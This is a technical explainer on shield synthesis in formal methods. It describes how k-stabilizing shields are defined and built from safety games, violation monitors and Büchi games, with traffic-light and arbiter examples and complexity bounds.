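# Shields that interfere briefly: k-stabilizing and admissible shields

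## What a shield does, and the games used to build one

A shield is a small component that sits at the output of a larger system and corrects the system's outputs while it runs. A synthesis program builds the shield automatically from a short list of safety rules, such as that two crossing roads never both have a green light, without changing the larger system. Shields come from formal methods, the part of computer science that uses logic and automata to establish what a program or circuit can do. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced them for digital hardware, and later work has applied them to drone operators and learning agents.

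Much of the research concerns how briefly a shield can interfere. A k-stabilizing shield guarantees that each period of interference ends within k time steps. For many specifications, no shield can guarantee such a bound. An admissible shield handles these by acting so that interference can end as soon as possible if the system cooperates. Both kinds use a few ideas from automata theory and games on finite graphs.

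Shields address the limits of two older methods, model checking and reactive synthesis. Model checking proves that a finished design obeys a rule by covering all of its possible behaviour, which can take too much computation for a large design. Reactive synthesis generates a correct design from a specification, but the specification has to be complete, and writing one can be as hard as building the design by hand. A shield needs only the few rules that must hold with certainty. The computation needed to build it depends on those rules and not on the size of the design, so a shield also suits a component bought from a third party without the source code. Bloem and colleagues add that a certifier could examine the shield, or the procedure that generates it, instead of the design behind it.

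### The loop, and why the shield must act at once

A shield checks the outputs of a system called the design, such as a circuit, a controller, a planner or a learning agent. In each discrete time step, the environment supplies an input, the design reads it and computes an output, and the shield reads both and either passes on the design's output or replaces it. Only the shield's output reaches the outside world. The shield sends nothing back to the design, which moves to its next state as if its own output had gone out. After a correction, the design's internal state may therefore no longer match the outputs that were actually sent, and this mismatch causes much of the difficulty in building good shields.

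Computer security already had ways to enforce rules on a running program. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. The monitors in *Edit Automata* can also suppress actions or insert extra ones. Falcone and colleagues buffered actions and released them once the sequence was known to be safe.

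None of this carries over to a reactive system, which answers its environment at every step for as long as it runs. A traffic light cannot skip a step while a monitor computes its decision, because whatever the lamps show in the meantime is itself an output, and drivers respond to it. Halting fails for a similar reason. Schneider had already noticed that no terminating monitor can enforce a policy that limits a user's wait for a resource to a fixed number of seconds, since time keeps passing after the program stops. Halting does work if the policy counts execution steps instead of seconds.

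Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, formalized the same-step requirement as a condition they call instantaneity. For every sequence of events σ, the enforcer E must return as many events as it received, so |E(σ)| = |σ|. It therefore cannot delay, insert or suppress events, only edit them. Their enforcer may also rewrite inputs before the program reads them, whereas a shield can change only outputs. The shield must choose each output before the next input arrives.

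### Correctness and minimum deviation

A shield must be correct, which means that its outputs must obey the specification whatever the design does. Correctness alone is easy to achieve and has very little value.

Consider a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The controller reads one input, p, which is 1 when an emergency vehicle approaches. It sets two outputs, h for the highway and f for the farm road, where 1 means green and 0 means red. The two rules are that the lights must never both be green and that both must be red when p = 1. A component that ignores the controller and always shows red on both roads obeys both rules, but no car ever crosses. The real controller may coordinate with neighbouring lights, read car sensors and pedestrian buttons, and adjust to the time of day and the weather. The two rules don't cover any of this, and the all-red component discards it all.

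The other aim is therefore minimum deviation ("minimum interference" in the 2015 paper), which means that the shield should change an output only when it must, and as little as possible. The reasoning is that the design probably meets many requirements that nobody wrote into the shield's specification, and copying its outputs is the best available way to keep them. An unlisted requirement can still fail at a step where the shield has to correct an output.

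With only these two rules, a truth table is enough to construct the shield. Its outputs are h′ and f′.

| p | h | f | h′ | f′ | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | copied |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | copied |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | copied |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | corrected |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | copied |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | corrected |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | corrected |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | corrected |

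When an emergency vehicle approaches, red for both roads is the only legal output, so those corrections involve no choice. When p = 0 and the controller shows green twice, the shield could legally turn either light red, or both. Bloem and colleagues keep the highway green. Reading down the columns gives

h′ = ¬p ∧ h

f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f

The shield lets the highway's green signal through unless there is an emergency, and the farm road's green signal through unless there is an emergency or the highway is also green. The optimised circuit has three gates and no memory.

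The shield needs no memory because each rule concerns a single step, but a rule about the order of the lights would require some. Rules that link one step to the next also create a worse problem, because an output can obey every rule and still leave the shield unable to prevent a later violation.

### Safety games and wrong outputs

The standard model for both the design and the shield is the Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that starts in a state q₀ and at each step reads an input, emits an output and moves to a new state. A function δ gives the new state and a function λ gives the output, each from the current state and input. Because λ depends on the current input, a Mealy machine can respond to an input in the same step. The traffic-light shield above is a single-state Mealy machine whose input is the triple (p, h, f).

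A safety automaton represents the specification. It has finitely many states, some of which are safe, and it moves among them as it reads the input and output of each step. A run is allowed if it never enters an unsafe state. An example in both the 2015 and the 2017 shield papers has one input bit i, one output bit o, and the states r0, r1 and rx, of which only rx is unsafe. The run begins in r0 and stays there while o = i. If o ≠ i, it moves to r1. From r1 it enters rx as soon as i is true, whatever o is.

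If the design emits o ≠ i in r0, the run moves to r1, which is still safe. But in r1 the next input alone decides whether the run reaches rx, and the shield cannot control inputs. The shield therefore has to act one step earlier, in r0, by replacing o with the value of i.

To find such points of no return in any specification, one treats the automaton as a safety game between two players. In each state, the environment picks an input, then the system picks an output, and the pair determines the next state. These choices produce an infinite sequence of states, called a play, and the system wins if every state in it is safe. A strategy for the system gives an output for each state and input. The winning region is the set of states from which some strategy wins against every sequence of inputs.

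An algorithm can compute the winning region by elimination. It starts with all the safe states and repeatedly deletes any state where some environment input leaves the system with no output that leads to a remaining state, until nothing changes. In the example, it starts with r0 and r1. It deletes r1 because the input i = true leads to rx under either output. It keeps r0 because the system can always set o = i. The winning region is {r0}.

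*Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) defines a wrong output as one that takes the run out of the winning region. So o ≠ i in r0 is wrong, although it leads to r1, which is a safe state. For the two-rule traffic light, leaving the winning region is the same as leaving the safe states, because the automaton has only one safe state and red for both roads is always available there. An output is therefore wrong exactly when a rule forbids it.

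A Mealy machine is a shield for a specification if, for every design, the design and the machine together satisfy the specification, and the machine copies the design's outputs unchanged until one of them is wrong. Because both conditions must hold for every design, the synthesis procedure can ignore how the design works inside.

The standard is worst-case. In r1 the input i might stay false forever, which would make the correction in r0 unnecessary. A shield corrects anyway because it cannot control the inputs, so it cannot wait to see whether i becomes true. The enforcer of Pinisetty and colleagues can change inputs. Their transparency condition requires it to pass any event that keeps the emitted sequence within the property, so it would let o ≠ i through and then change i to false in r1 if necessary.

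### Attractors and Büchi games

The definition so far places no limit on deviation after the design's first wrong output. A machine that copied the design until then and deviated forever afterwards would still count as a shield. Ruling this out requires that the deviation eventually end, but a safety game can only express requirements that something never happen.

The basic tool is the attractor, the set of all states from which the system can force the play into a given set of accepting states, whatever the inputs. Each state in the attractor has a step number, the smallest number of steps within which the system can force a visit to an accepting state. Accepting states have number 0, and the other numbers are assigned by working backwards from them. A state gets number n + 1 if it has no number yet and, for every input, the system has an output leading to a state numbered n or less.

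An example game has four states, A, B, C and D, and A is accepting. In B, the system has an output that leads to A under every input, so B has number 1. In C, the input decides whether the play goes to A or B. The environment can choose B, so C has number 2. In D, some input keeps the play in D whatever the system does, so D gets no number and lies outside the attractor.

In a Büchi game, the system wins by reaching the accepting set infinitely often. Suppose A always leads to C. The system then wins from A, B or C, because the play can return to A at least once every three steps. It does not win from D. If A led to D instead, the first visit to A could also be the last, and the system would not win from any state. Algorithms for Büchi games therefore nest two computations. The inner one computes an attractor, the outer one discards accepting states from which the system cannot force another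 visit, and the two alternate until the set stops changing. For a graph with m states and n edges, Könighofer and colleagues give a running time of order m · n for Büchi games, compared with m + n for safety games.

In shield construction, the accepting states are those in which the shield has finished interfering. So a state's step number is the smallest number of steps within which the shield can guarantee to finish from that state.

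### Robust and resilient systems before 2015

By 2014, work closely related to shields had considered how a synthesised system should behave when its environment violates the system's assumptions. In standard synthesis, the system must meet its guarantees only if the environment meets those assumptions, so any behaviour is acceptable once an assumption fails. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a flight control system built for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the system could stop serving all planes and still meet its specification.

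Robust synthesis tries to keep a system's errors in proportion to those of its environment. *Synthesizing Robust Systems* (Bloem, Greimel and colleagues) defines a system as k-robust if its number of errors never exceeds k times the number of environment errors, plus a constant. Its example is an arbiter that must grant each of two clients' requests in the next step and never grant both clients at once, on the assumption that the clients never make requests together. Three arbiters that satisfy this specification behave differently when the clients break the assumption. One, produced by a synthesis tool, fails for ever after a single double request. If both clients make requests at every step, a 2-robust arbiter ends up serving neither, at two errors per step, while a 1-robust arbiter keeps serving one of them. *Synthesizing robust systems* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) requires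 that the system return to normal operation with as few errors as possible after a temporary violation of the safety assumptions. The 2014 survey on assumptions notes that such methods optimise against the worst possible environment, so the resulting system may do less than it could in a more cooperative one.

The other related notion is k-resilience. In *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012) call a system k-resilient if it can survive any number of bursts of up to k faults each, as long as the fault-free periods between bursts are long enough for it to recover. They test for this with a game that combines a safety condition with an attractor-like one. The system must stay inside a good region until the first fault, then return to it even if up to k faults occur in total.

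Their arithmetic shows why bursts are the right thing to count. In their example, a flight lasts 20 hours, a fault occurs every 10 hours on average, and each repair takes 36 seconds. A system that tolerates one fault in total has a 59.4% chance of encountering more than one. A system that tolerates one fault per burst is in danger only if another fault occurs during the 36-second repair. The chance of that is about one in a thousand after any given fault, so the risk for the whole flight falls to 0.2%.

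Ehlers and Topcu adapted the notion to generalized reactivity(1), a format for assumptions and guarantees that allows efficient synthesis. In their version, the system must meet its guarantees as long as at most k violations of its safety assumptions, called glitches, occur between sufficiently long glitch-free periods. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) gives a small example, a delivery robot that must reach a target region on request and never hit an obstacle. The assumptions are that the robot's x and y coordinates change as the controller commands, and synthesis can produce a controller that tolerates one violation of either.

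In k-resilience, k is a number of glitches. Recovery must be possible in finite time, but k does not limit how long it takes. *Shield Synthesis*, by Bloem and colleagues, contrasts this with its own k, which limits the number of steps in the recovery period. Robust and resilient synthesis produce a complete system and protect it from its environment's mistakes, whereas a shield corrects the mistakes of a system that someone else built.

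## The k-stabilizing shield as defined in 2015

Bloem and colleagues defined the k-stabilizing shield in two stages. They first required that a shield deviate from the design only in proportion to how badly the design violates the specification, without specifying how to measure deviation or violation. They then chose measures that limit each recovery phase to k steps.

### Deviation in proportion to the violation

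The specification φ is a set of rules. A designer may already know that the design obeys some of them, for instance because a model checker has proved it. A shield is generic if it works for every design that obeys those known rules. If a design breaks one of them, the shield may behave arbitrarily from then on, which lets the synthesis program build a smaller shield. The experiments in the 2015 paper don't use this option, so the definitions below leave it out.

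The general condition needs two distances, both of which take whole numbers or infinity as values. An output trace distance, dσ, compares the sequence of outputs from the design with the sequence from the shield. It must have three properties:

- dσ is 0 if the two sequences are identical.
- If both sequences grow by the same output, dσ stays the same.
- If they grow by different outputs, dσ increases.

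The simplest such distance is the number of steps at which the sequences differ. Another is a weighted count that, for example, adds 1 for changing a single traffic light and 2 for changing both. Under either measure, the distance never shrinks as the run continues, so later agreement cannot cancel an earlier deviation.

A language distance, dL, measures how badly a trace of inputs and outputs violates φ. The only requirement is that dL be 0 for every trace that satisfies φ. Bloem and colleagues suggest that dL can be the smallest distance, measured by dσ, between the design's outputs and any output sequence that would have been legal for the same inputs. If dσ counts the steps at which the outputs differ, dL is the smallest number of outputs that someone who knew the whole run would have to change to make it legal.

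A machine S is an optimal generic shield if two conditions hold for every input sequence x and every output sequence y from the design. Writing S(x, y) for the shield's outputs, they are

dL(φ, (x, S(x, y))) = 0

dσ(y, S(x, y)) ≤ dL(φ, (x, y))

The first condition is correctness, and the second is minimum deviation. If the design makes no mistake, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0, so the shield must copy every output. If the design makes a small mistake, the shield may make only a small change.

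An optimal generic shield therefore cannot deviate while the design could still avoid a violation. Suppose it did. The design's trace up to that step would have a continuation that satisfies φ, so dL would be 0 for the full trace. But dσ becomes positive when the shield deviates and cannot decrease afterwards, so dσ would be greater than dL on the full trace, which contradicts the second condition.

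The proof is short because the condition is evaluated in hindsight, but this is also the condition's weakness. In the earlier example with states r0, r1 and rx, a shield has to correct o ≠ i in r0 at once, because otherwise a true input at the next step would make a violation unavoidable. But if the input then stays false forever, the design's trace was legal all along, so dL is 0 and the correction was forbidden. With step counting as the measure, this specification therefore has no optimal generic shield.

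The proof calls a violation avoidable if some future inputs and outputs avoid it. For the k-stabilizing shield, Bloem and colleagues instead use the worst-case test for wrong outputs, which considers every possible future input.

### The counter and fail-safe mode

When the design emits a wrong output, a k-stabilizing shield may deviate for at most k consecutive steps, including the step of the wrong output. A counter c, which starts at 0, tracks these steps. A wrong output sets c to k in the next state, and c then falls by 1 at each step until it reaches 0. The shield may deviate at a step only if c is above 0 in the state that follows.

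For k = 3, a single wrong output at step 1 gives the following sequence.

| Step | c before the step | c after the step | May the shield deviate? | If the design errs again at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong output) | 0 | 3 | yes | |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | yes | fail-safe mode |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | yes | fail-safe mode |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | no | new recovery phase, c returns to 3 |

The recovery phase is over at step 4, and the shield must copy the design unless the design makes a new mistake, which starts another three-step recovery phase. A mistake at step 2 or 3, when c is above 1, sends the shield into fail-safe mode.

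In fail-safe mode, the shield still enforces every rule in φ but no longer tries to follow the design. It never leaves this mode, which Könighofer and colleagues described in 2017 as losing the ability to recover. A traffic-light shield in this mode could show red on both roads forever.

A 1-stabilizing shield never enters fail-safe mode, because its counter takes only the values 0 and 1 and the mode requires a value above 1. Each recovery phase ends in the step that started it, so a second error cannot occur during recovery. If the design errs at every step, the shield starts a new recovery phase at every step. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) summarizes the k-step rule as meaning that violations cannot be consecutive. That is true for k of 2 or more, but a 1-stabilizing shield can handle consecutive violations.

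Bloem and colleagues justify fail-safe mode by assuming that violations are rare. This assumption makes a k-stabilizing shield more likely to exist, because the shield has to guarantee recovery only from errors that are far enough apart. The assumption is optional, since a shield can treat an error during recovery like any other by resetting c to k instead of entering fail-safe mode, but such a shield may not exist for some specifications. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) names two practical limits of k-stabilizing shields: they assume that no further errors occur during recovery, and no finite k exists for many safety-critical systems.

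To fit the counter into the general framework, Bloem and colleagues choose two distances that take only the values 0 and infinity. The language distance dL is 0 until the shield enters fail-safe mode and infinite afterwards. The trace distance dσ is 0 until the shield deviates outside a recovery phase and infinite afterwards. Until the shield enters fail-safe mode, the inequality dσ ≤ dL allows deviations during recovery (0 ≤ 0) but forbids them at any other time (∞ ≤ 0). In fail-safe mode, dL is infinite, so any deviation is allowed.

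The framework requires dσ to increase whenever the outputs differ, but this dσ stays at 0 when they differ during recovery. Without that exception, the shield could not correct o ≠ i in r0. The proof above relied on the increase, so as written it doesn't apply to k-stabilizing shields. These shields still wait for a wrong output before they deviate, because the counter is 0 until one occurs.

The correctness condition has a similar gap. Taken literally, it would let the shield emit a trace with a single isolated violation, because dL is 0 for such a trace. The paper's basic definition of a shield rules this out by requiring the combined system to satisfy φ, and the safety game used to build the shield imposes the same requirement. These gaps are in the notation and do not affect the shields the method produces. Könighofer and colleagues later restated the k-step bound in terms of transmission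 errors.

### Two shields for one traffic light

The bound on recovery matters because a correction can cause further deviations. Könighofer and colleagues show this with traffic lights at a crossing, whose controller has no inputs. Its outputs are rr, rg, gr and gg, where the letters give the lights on the first and second roads, r for red and g for green. The output gg is forbidden, and the lights must pass through rr when switching between gr and rg.

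Suppose the controller emits rr, gg, gr, gr, rr. Two shields, SA and SB, correct this sequence differently.

| Step | Controller | SA | SB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rr | rr (copied) | rr (copied) |
| 2 | gg | rg (corrected) | rr (corrected) |
| 3 | gr | rr (corrected) | gr (copied) |
| 4 | gr | gr (copied) | gr (copied) |
| 5 | rr | rr (copied) | rr (copied) |

Both shields copy the first output, rr, and have to replace gg at step 2, where any of the other three outputs is legal. SA outputs rg, which gives the second road a green light. At step 3 the controller outputs gr, but the lights cannot go straight from rg to gr, so SA has to deviate again and emit rr. It can follow the controller from step 4. SB outputs rr at step 2. The lights can go from rr to gr, so SB can follow the controller from step 3.

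The controller made only one mistake. Its output gr at step 3 would have been legal if it had emitted rr or gr at step 2, so the shield need not treat it as a second error. SA's extra deviation comes entirely from its choice of correction.

That choice would have done no harm if the controller had continued with rg or rr. Correcting gg to gr would have worked for the sequence in the table, but would have failed if the controller had continued with rg. The shield must choose a correction before the next output arrives, and only rr works for every continuation. Every output except gg is legal after rr, and another gg would be a new error whichever correction the shield chose.

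SB's behaviour is possible with k = 1, but SA's needs k = 2. With k = 1, the counter falls back to 0 during step 3, so the shield has to copy gr there. Copying gr after rg would be illegal, so a 1-stabilizing shield cannot correct gg to rg at step 2.

For these two rules, a shield that always corrects to rr even meets the stricter standard of counting steps in hindsight. It deviates only when the controller emits gg or switches directly between gr and rg. Any legal sequence must change each gg and at least one output of each direct switch. After correcting a switch, the shield has emitted rr, so the next switch it corrects involves two later outputs. This means that no two of its corrections address the same fault, so no legal sequence could differ from the controller's at fewer steps.

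Bloem and colleagues observed the same choice in a test on a controller from a verification tool's manual. They used the highway crossing from the earlier example, added the rule against direct switches, and planted two bugs. One made the controller switch the green light directly from the farm road to the highway when the last car left the crossing at a particular moment. The other left the farm road's light green when an emergency vehicle approached.

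In the published run of 15 steps, each bug caused one wrong output, and the shield changed only those two outputs. For the direct switch, the shield showed red on both roads for one step and then passed on the controller's green light for the highway. Bloem and colleagues note that a 2-stabilizing shield could have kept the farm road green instead, with a second deviation in the next step. For the emergency vehicle, the shield used in the run turned the farm road red as well.

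In the traffic light example, one correction works however the design continues, but some specifications allow no such correction. An appendix to the extended version of Bloem and colleagues' paper describes a design with two output bits, o1 and o2, that must either keep o1 true and o2 false forever or keep o1 false forever. Suppose its first output sets both bits to true, which fits neither pattern. The shield must replace this output with one that fits a pattern, which commits it to that pattern. If the design then follows the other pattern, the shield can never agree with it again without violating the specification. The design can do this whichever pattern the shield picks, so no k-stabilizing shield exists for any finite k.

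### What k leaves unbounded

If a k-stabilizing shield exists, k limits the number of consecutive steps of deviation that each error can cause, but not the total number of steps at which the shield deviates. With k = 2, a design that errs at every other step never triggers fail-safe mode, because each new error occurs when the counter is 1. The shield may still deviate at every step of the run. Under the definition, this is a succession of two-step recovery phases.

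The error rate also affects how long the k-step guarantee lasts. Suppose k = 5 and each output is wrong with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others. About 0.4% of errors are followed by another within four steps, which triggers fail-safe mode. On average, the shield therefore enters fail-safe mode and permanently loses the guarantee after about 250 errors, or 250,000 steps. At one step per second, that is just under three days. Clustered errors would end the guarantee sooner.

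The size of a correction does not affect k either. In the traffic-light example, SB replaces gg with rr, changing both lights, while SA replaces gg with rg, changing only one. SB has the better bound despite its larger first correction because it deviates at fewer steps. The general framework could account for size through a weighted trace distance, but the k-stabilizing shield treats all differences between outputs alike.

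A count of steps would not distinguish a slight adjustment from a complete reversal. This may not matter much for a traffic light, but the two are very different interventions for a steering angle or a motor speed. The 2015 method works with Boolean outputs, and Wu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Shield Synthesis for Real* that Boolean shields do not handle the real-valued signals common in physical systems.

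A correction can also substantially disrupt the design's task even when the recovery phase is short. Könighofer and colleagues describe an arbiter that grants two resources to its clients. Whenever a request arrives, the arbiter grants both resources, although the safety rule requires it to grant exactly one. The shield corrects each of these outputs by granting only resource 2. At the next step there is no request, the shield copies the arbiter's output, and the recovery phase ends after a single deviation.

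The same thing happens at every later request. The shielded arbiter never grants resource 1, although the arbiter alone granted each resource infinitely often. A client that needs resource 1 therefore waits forever, even though no recovery phase lasts longer than one step.

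## How the 2015 method builds a k-stabilizing shield

Bloem and colleagues express the definition of a k-stabilizing shield as a safety game and solve it with a standard algorithm. The shield's opponent chooses both the environment's input and the design's output, so a winning strategy works for every design. Most of the difficulty lies in defining the game's rules, which must determine when the design has made an error, because this is no longer obvious after the first error.

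The method has five steps. The first three build monitors, small automata that read the outputs at each time step. A violation monitor detects the design's errors and runs the counter c. A validity monitor checks any rules the designer already knows the design obeys, and a deviation monitor records whether the shield changed the last output. The last two steps combine the monitors and the specification automaton into one game and solve it.

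### The violation monitor

The method builds the violation monitor from the safety automaton for the rules that the shield must enforce. It computes the winning region, and the monitor treats any output that leaves this region as wrong. Until the first wrong output, the monitor tracks exactly one state, because each input and output together determine the next state.

After a wrong output, the monitor has no state from which it can usefully continue checking the design. Continuing requires knowing which correct output a fault-free design would have sent instead. This can't be inferred from the wrong output, or from the shield's correction, because the design never receives that correction.

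The highway crossing, with all three rules, shows why this matters. As before, p = 1 means an emergency vehicle is approaching. Each output lists the highway's light first, so gr means green for the highway and red for the farm road. The automaton has three safe states: H after gr, F after rg, and B after rr. All three are in the winning region because rr is always legal.

Suppose the automaton is in F, no emergency vehicle is near, and the controller emits gg. The legal outputs were rg, which leads to F, and rr, which leads to B. A monitor that treated gg as rg would continue from F. If the controller then emitted gr, this monitor would record a second error, because the lights cannot switch directly from rg to gr. But gr is legal if gg should have been rr. With k = 1, the false alarm would start a new recovery phase, so the shield would not have to copy a correct output. With k ≥ 2, it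 would put the shield into fail-safe mode permanently.

The shield method builds on a 2014 method for synthesizing robust systems, which relied on heuristics and user input to choose the state from which to continue after an error. The violation monitor avoids this choice by tracking every state that a correct output could have led to. After gg in F, it tracks both F and B, written FB. At each later step, it drops the tracked states in which the new output is wrong and moves the rest forward. It records another error only if the output is wrong in all of them, a policy that Bloem and colleagues call "innocent until proved guilty".

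In automata theory, this technique is called a subset construction because each state of the new automaton is a set of states of the old one. It produces the following transitions for the crossing.

| Tracked states | p = 1, any output but rr | rr | p = 0, gg | p = 0, gr | p = 0, rg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | B (error) | B | HB (error) | H | HB (error) |
| B | B (error) | B | HFB (error) | H | F |
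| F | B (error) | B | FB (error) | FB (error) | F |
| HB | B (error) | B | HFB (error) | H | F |
| FB | B (error) | B | HFB (error) | H | F |
| HFB | B (error) | B | HFB (error) | H | F |

In the row for FB, the output gr is not an error, because it is correct from B. It is wrong from F, so the monitor drops F and moves to H. If p = 1 and the controller emits rg instead, the output is wrong from both states and the monitor records an error. B is then the only possible state, because rr was the only legal output and it leads only to B.

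A set of tracked states can grow only when an error occurs, because each state has at most one successor after a correct output. At this crossing, a single correct output always reduces the set to one state.

The rows for B, HB, FB and HFB are identical because every output that is legal in H or F is also legal in B and leads to the same state. Tracking the larger sets therefore has the same effect as tracking B alone. Many specifications have no state that covers the others in this way, and the number of different sets can then become very large.

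The complete monitor pairs each tracked set with a value of the counter c and adds a fail-safe state. The counter follows the rules given earlier, except that an output counts as an error only if it is wrong from every tracked state. If an error occurs when c is 0 or 1, the monitor next tracks all the winning states that some other output could have reached from a tracked state under the same input.

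The more states the monitor tracks, the fewer outputs count as errors. This leniency towards the design makes the shield harder to build, because the shield may deviate only during the k steps that start with an error. Bloem and colleagues mention an even more lenient variant, which continues from all states of the automaton after an error and so does not assume that the erroneous output was meant to be legal. This would change nothing at the crossing, because every set that follows an error already contains B. The subset construction has outlasted the rest of the 2015 method, and *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* still uses it in its account of admissible shields.

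### From the monitors to a game

The validity monitor tracks the rules that the design is known to obey and has one extra bit. The bit starts as false and becomes true permanently if the design leaves the winning region for those rules. From then on, every state of the game counts as safe, so the shield may do anything. The synthesis program can use this freedom to find a smaller shield.

The deviation monitor has two states, t0 and t1. It is in t0 if the shield's last output matched the design's and in t1 if it did not.

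The last component is the automaton for the whole specification. It reads the shield's outputs, which reach the outside world, whereas the violation and validity monitors read the design's. The game therefore follows two runs, one on each set of outputs. These runs can diverge after a correction, and the shield must choose corrections that let it soon copy the design again.

In each round, the opponent picks an input and a design output, the shield picks its own output, and all four components move. As long as the design has not broken a known rule, a game state is safe if it meets two conditions:

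- The shield's run is in a safe state of the specification.
- If c is 0, the deviation monitor is in t0.

The first condition is correctness, and the second is the k-step limit on deviation. The fail-safe state has no counter, so only the correctness condition applies there.

One move at the crossing shows how the game selects a correction. Suppose k = 1, both runs are in H, p = 0, and the controller emits gg. The violation monitor moves to HB and sets c to 1. The shield can legally send gr or rr.

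If the shield sends gr, its own run stays in H. Suppose the controller then emits rg. The monitor accepts this output because it is correct from B, and c falls to 0. The shield now has to copy rg, but rg is illegal in H. Copying it would violate the specification, and changing it would break the limit on deviation, so the shield loses the game if it sends gr.

If the shield sends rr instead, its run moves to B, where the shield can copy any output that the monitor accepts. The program finds that rr is the better correction by eliminating the game states from which the shield could be forced to lose.

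The elimination is the standard computation of a winning region. If the initial state survives, the shield can answer every input and design output in each surviving state with at least one reply that leads to a surviving state. A strategy fixes one such reply for each combination of state, input and design output. The shield is a Mealy machine whose states are the game states and whose output function is the strategy.

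If the initial state does not survive, no shield exists for that k. The procedure starts with k = 1 and adds 1 after each failure, so its first success gives the smallest possible k. A larger k makes the game easier because the shield has more time to deviate after an error, and because more second errors arrive during recovery, after which the shield no longer has to follow the design. Any shield that works for k therefore also works for k + 1.

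### The size of the game

The running time follows from the number of game states. Let |R| be the number of states in the combined automaton for the rules that the shield must enforce, and |V| the number in the combined automaton for the rules that the design is known to obey. The components have at most the following numbers of states:

- The violation monitor has (k + 1) · 2^|R| + 1, for each set of tracked states with each counter value, plus the fail-safe state.
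- The validity monitor has 2 · |V|, because of its additional bit.
- The deviation monitor has 2.
- The automaton for the whole specification has |R| · |V|.

Multiplying these gives the maximum number of game states, x:

x = ((k + 1) · 2^|R| + 1) · 2|V| · 2 · |R||V|

Apart from constant factors, x grows as k · 2^|R| · |V|² · |R|. The game graph has at most x² edges, since each state can lead to at most x others. The time needed to solve a safety game is proportional to the number of states plus the number of edges, so the worst case is of order x². Squaring gives the bound of Bloem and colleagues:

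O(k² · 2^(2|R|) · |V|⁴ · |R|²)

This is the cost for one value of k, and trying every value from 1 to k brings the total to order k³.

The bound does not depend on the size of the design, but it is exponential in |R| because of the subset construction. One more state in the automaton doubles the number of possible sets of states and roughly quadruples the bound. Adding a rule can increase the bound much more, because combining automata multiplies their sizes. A rule with three states and a rule with four can produce an automaton with twelve, and so up to 4,096 sets.

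In practice the program usually needs far fewer states than the formula allows. For the crossing with k = 1, the formula allows 528 game states if the unsafe state is included in |R|, but three are enough to describe the shield's behaviour. Wu, Zeng and Wang re-ran the 2015 algorithm on a larger set of benchmarks in *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error* (2016). For one set of rules with an 18-state automaton, the formula with k = 2 allows about 57 million game states, while the shield they obtained has 370.

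The bound can also understate the computation required, because it counts at most one edge between any two states, while a program may have to examine every combination of input and output signals that could lead from one to the other. *Rabin Games Revisited* (Di Stasio and Vardi, 2026) counts each combination of the players' actions separately, which makes the transition relation the largest part of the game. With three Boolean inputs and six Boolean outputs, a state of the shield game has 2⁹ possible moves for the opponent and 2⁶ replies to each, or 32,768 combinations. Symbolic methods can often treat many of these together, but the number of signals still affects the amount of computation.

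### Deciding whether any k works

If a specification admits no finite k, like the earlier one with two incompatible output patterns, raising k step by step never succeeds. The tool stops at a limit set by the user, who then cannot tell whether a larger k would have worked. The appendix to the extended version of the 2015 paper solves this problem with a Büchi game, in which the system must visit accepting states infinitely often.

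The Büchi game replaces c with a counter d that takes only the values 0, 1 and 2. The value 2 means that recovery is still under way, however long it has lasted. An error sets d to 2. If d is already 2, the shield enters fail-safe mode instead. The shield also has an extra output, r, which it uses to end recovery. Setting r to true lowers d from 2 to 1, and the next step without an error lowers it to 0. As before, the shield may deviate only if the counter is above 0 in the next state.

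So far, nothing stops the shield from leaving r false and deviating forever. The winning condition therefore requires d to be 0 or 1 infinitely often. Correctness and the limit on deviation must hold at every step, which a Büchi condition cannot express directly, so the game has two more bits. One becomes true if the shield's outputs ever violate the specification, and the other if the shield ever deviates when it isn't allowed to. Once true, a bit stays true. The accepting states are those where both bits are false and d is at most 1. The fail-safe state must also be accepting, which is implicit in the appendix and explicit in the 2017 version.

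Ending recovery infinitely often is a weaker requirement than ending it within a fixed number of steps. A shield could take 2 steps to recover from the first error, 4 from the second, 8 from the third and so on. Bloem and colleagues point out that such a shield would need infinite memory. But if the system can win a Büchi game, it can win with a memoryless strategy, in which each reply depends only on the current game state and the opponent's move.

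With a memoryless winning strategy, no recovery phase lasts more steps than the game has states. If one did, some state would occur twice without an accepting state in between. The opponent could then repeat the moves that led from the first occurrence to the second, the shield would repeat its replies, and recovery would never end. That contradicts the assumption that the strategy wins. The Büchi game therefore has a winning strategy exactly when a k-stabilizing shield exists for some finite k.

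Solving the Büchi game also gives a value for k. The solution uses two nested computations, and each iteration of the inner one covers one more step. The number of inner iterations in the last round of the outer computation is the most steps the shield can need to finish recovering.

This k may not be the smallest possible, because every error sets d to 2, so recovery in the Büchi game takes at least two steps even if a 1-stabilizing shield exists. Bloem and colleagues suggest starting from this k and lowering it with the original safety game until no strategy exists.

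They say the Büchi game may take longer to solve than a safety game, which fits the running times given earlier. But *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) cites a faster algorithm for Büchi games, whose running time grows with the square of the number of states. If the graph is as dense as the 2015 bound assumes, with up to x² edges, that running time grows no faster than the time needed to solve the safety game. The three-valued counter also keeps the game from growing with k. Worst-case running time alone is therefore little reason to avoid the test.

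### What the tool could build

The 2015 experiments use the safety game and increase k step by step. The Python tool combines the rules and performs the subset construction by listing the states one by one. It then solves the game with binary decision diagrams, which store large sets of states as compact graphs. It can write the shield as a hardware description and pass it to a model checker for verification.

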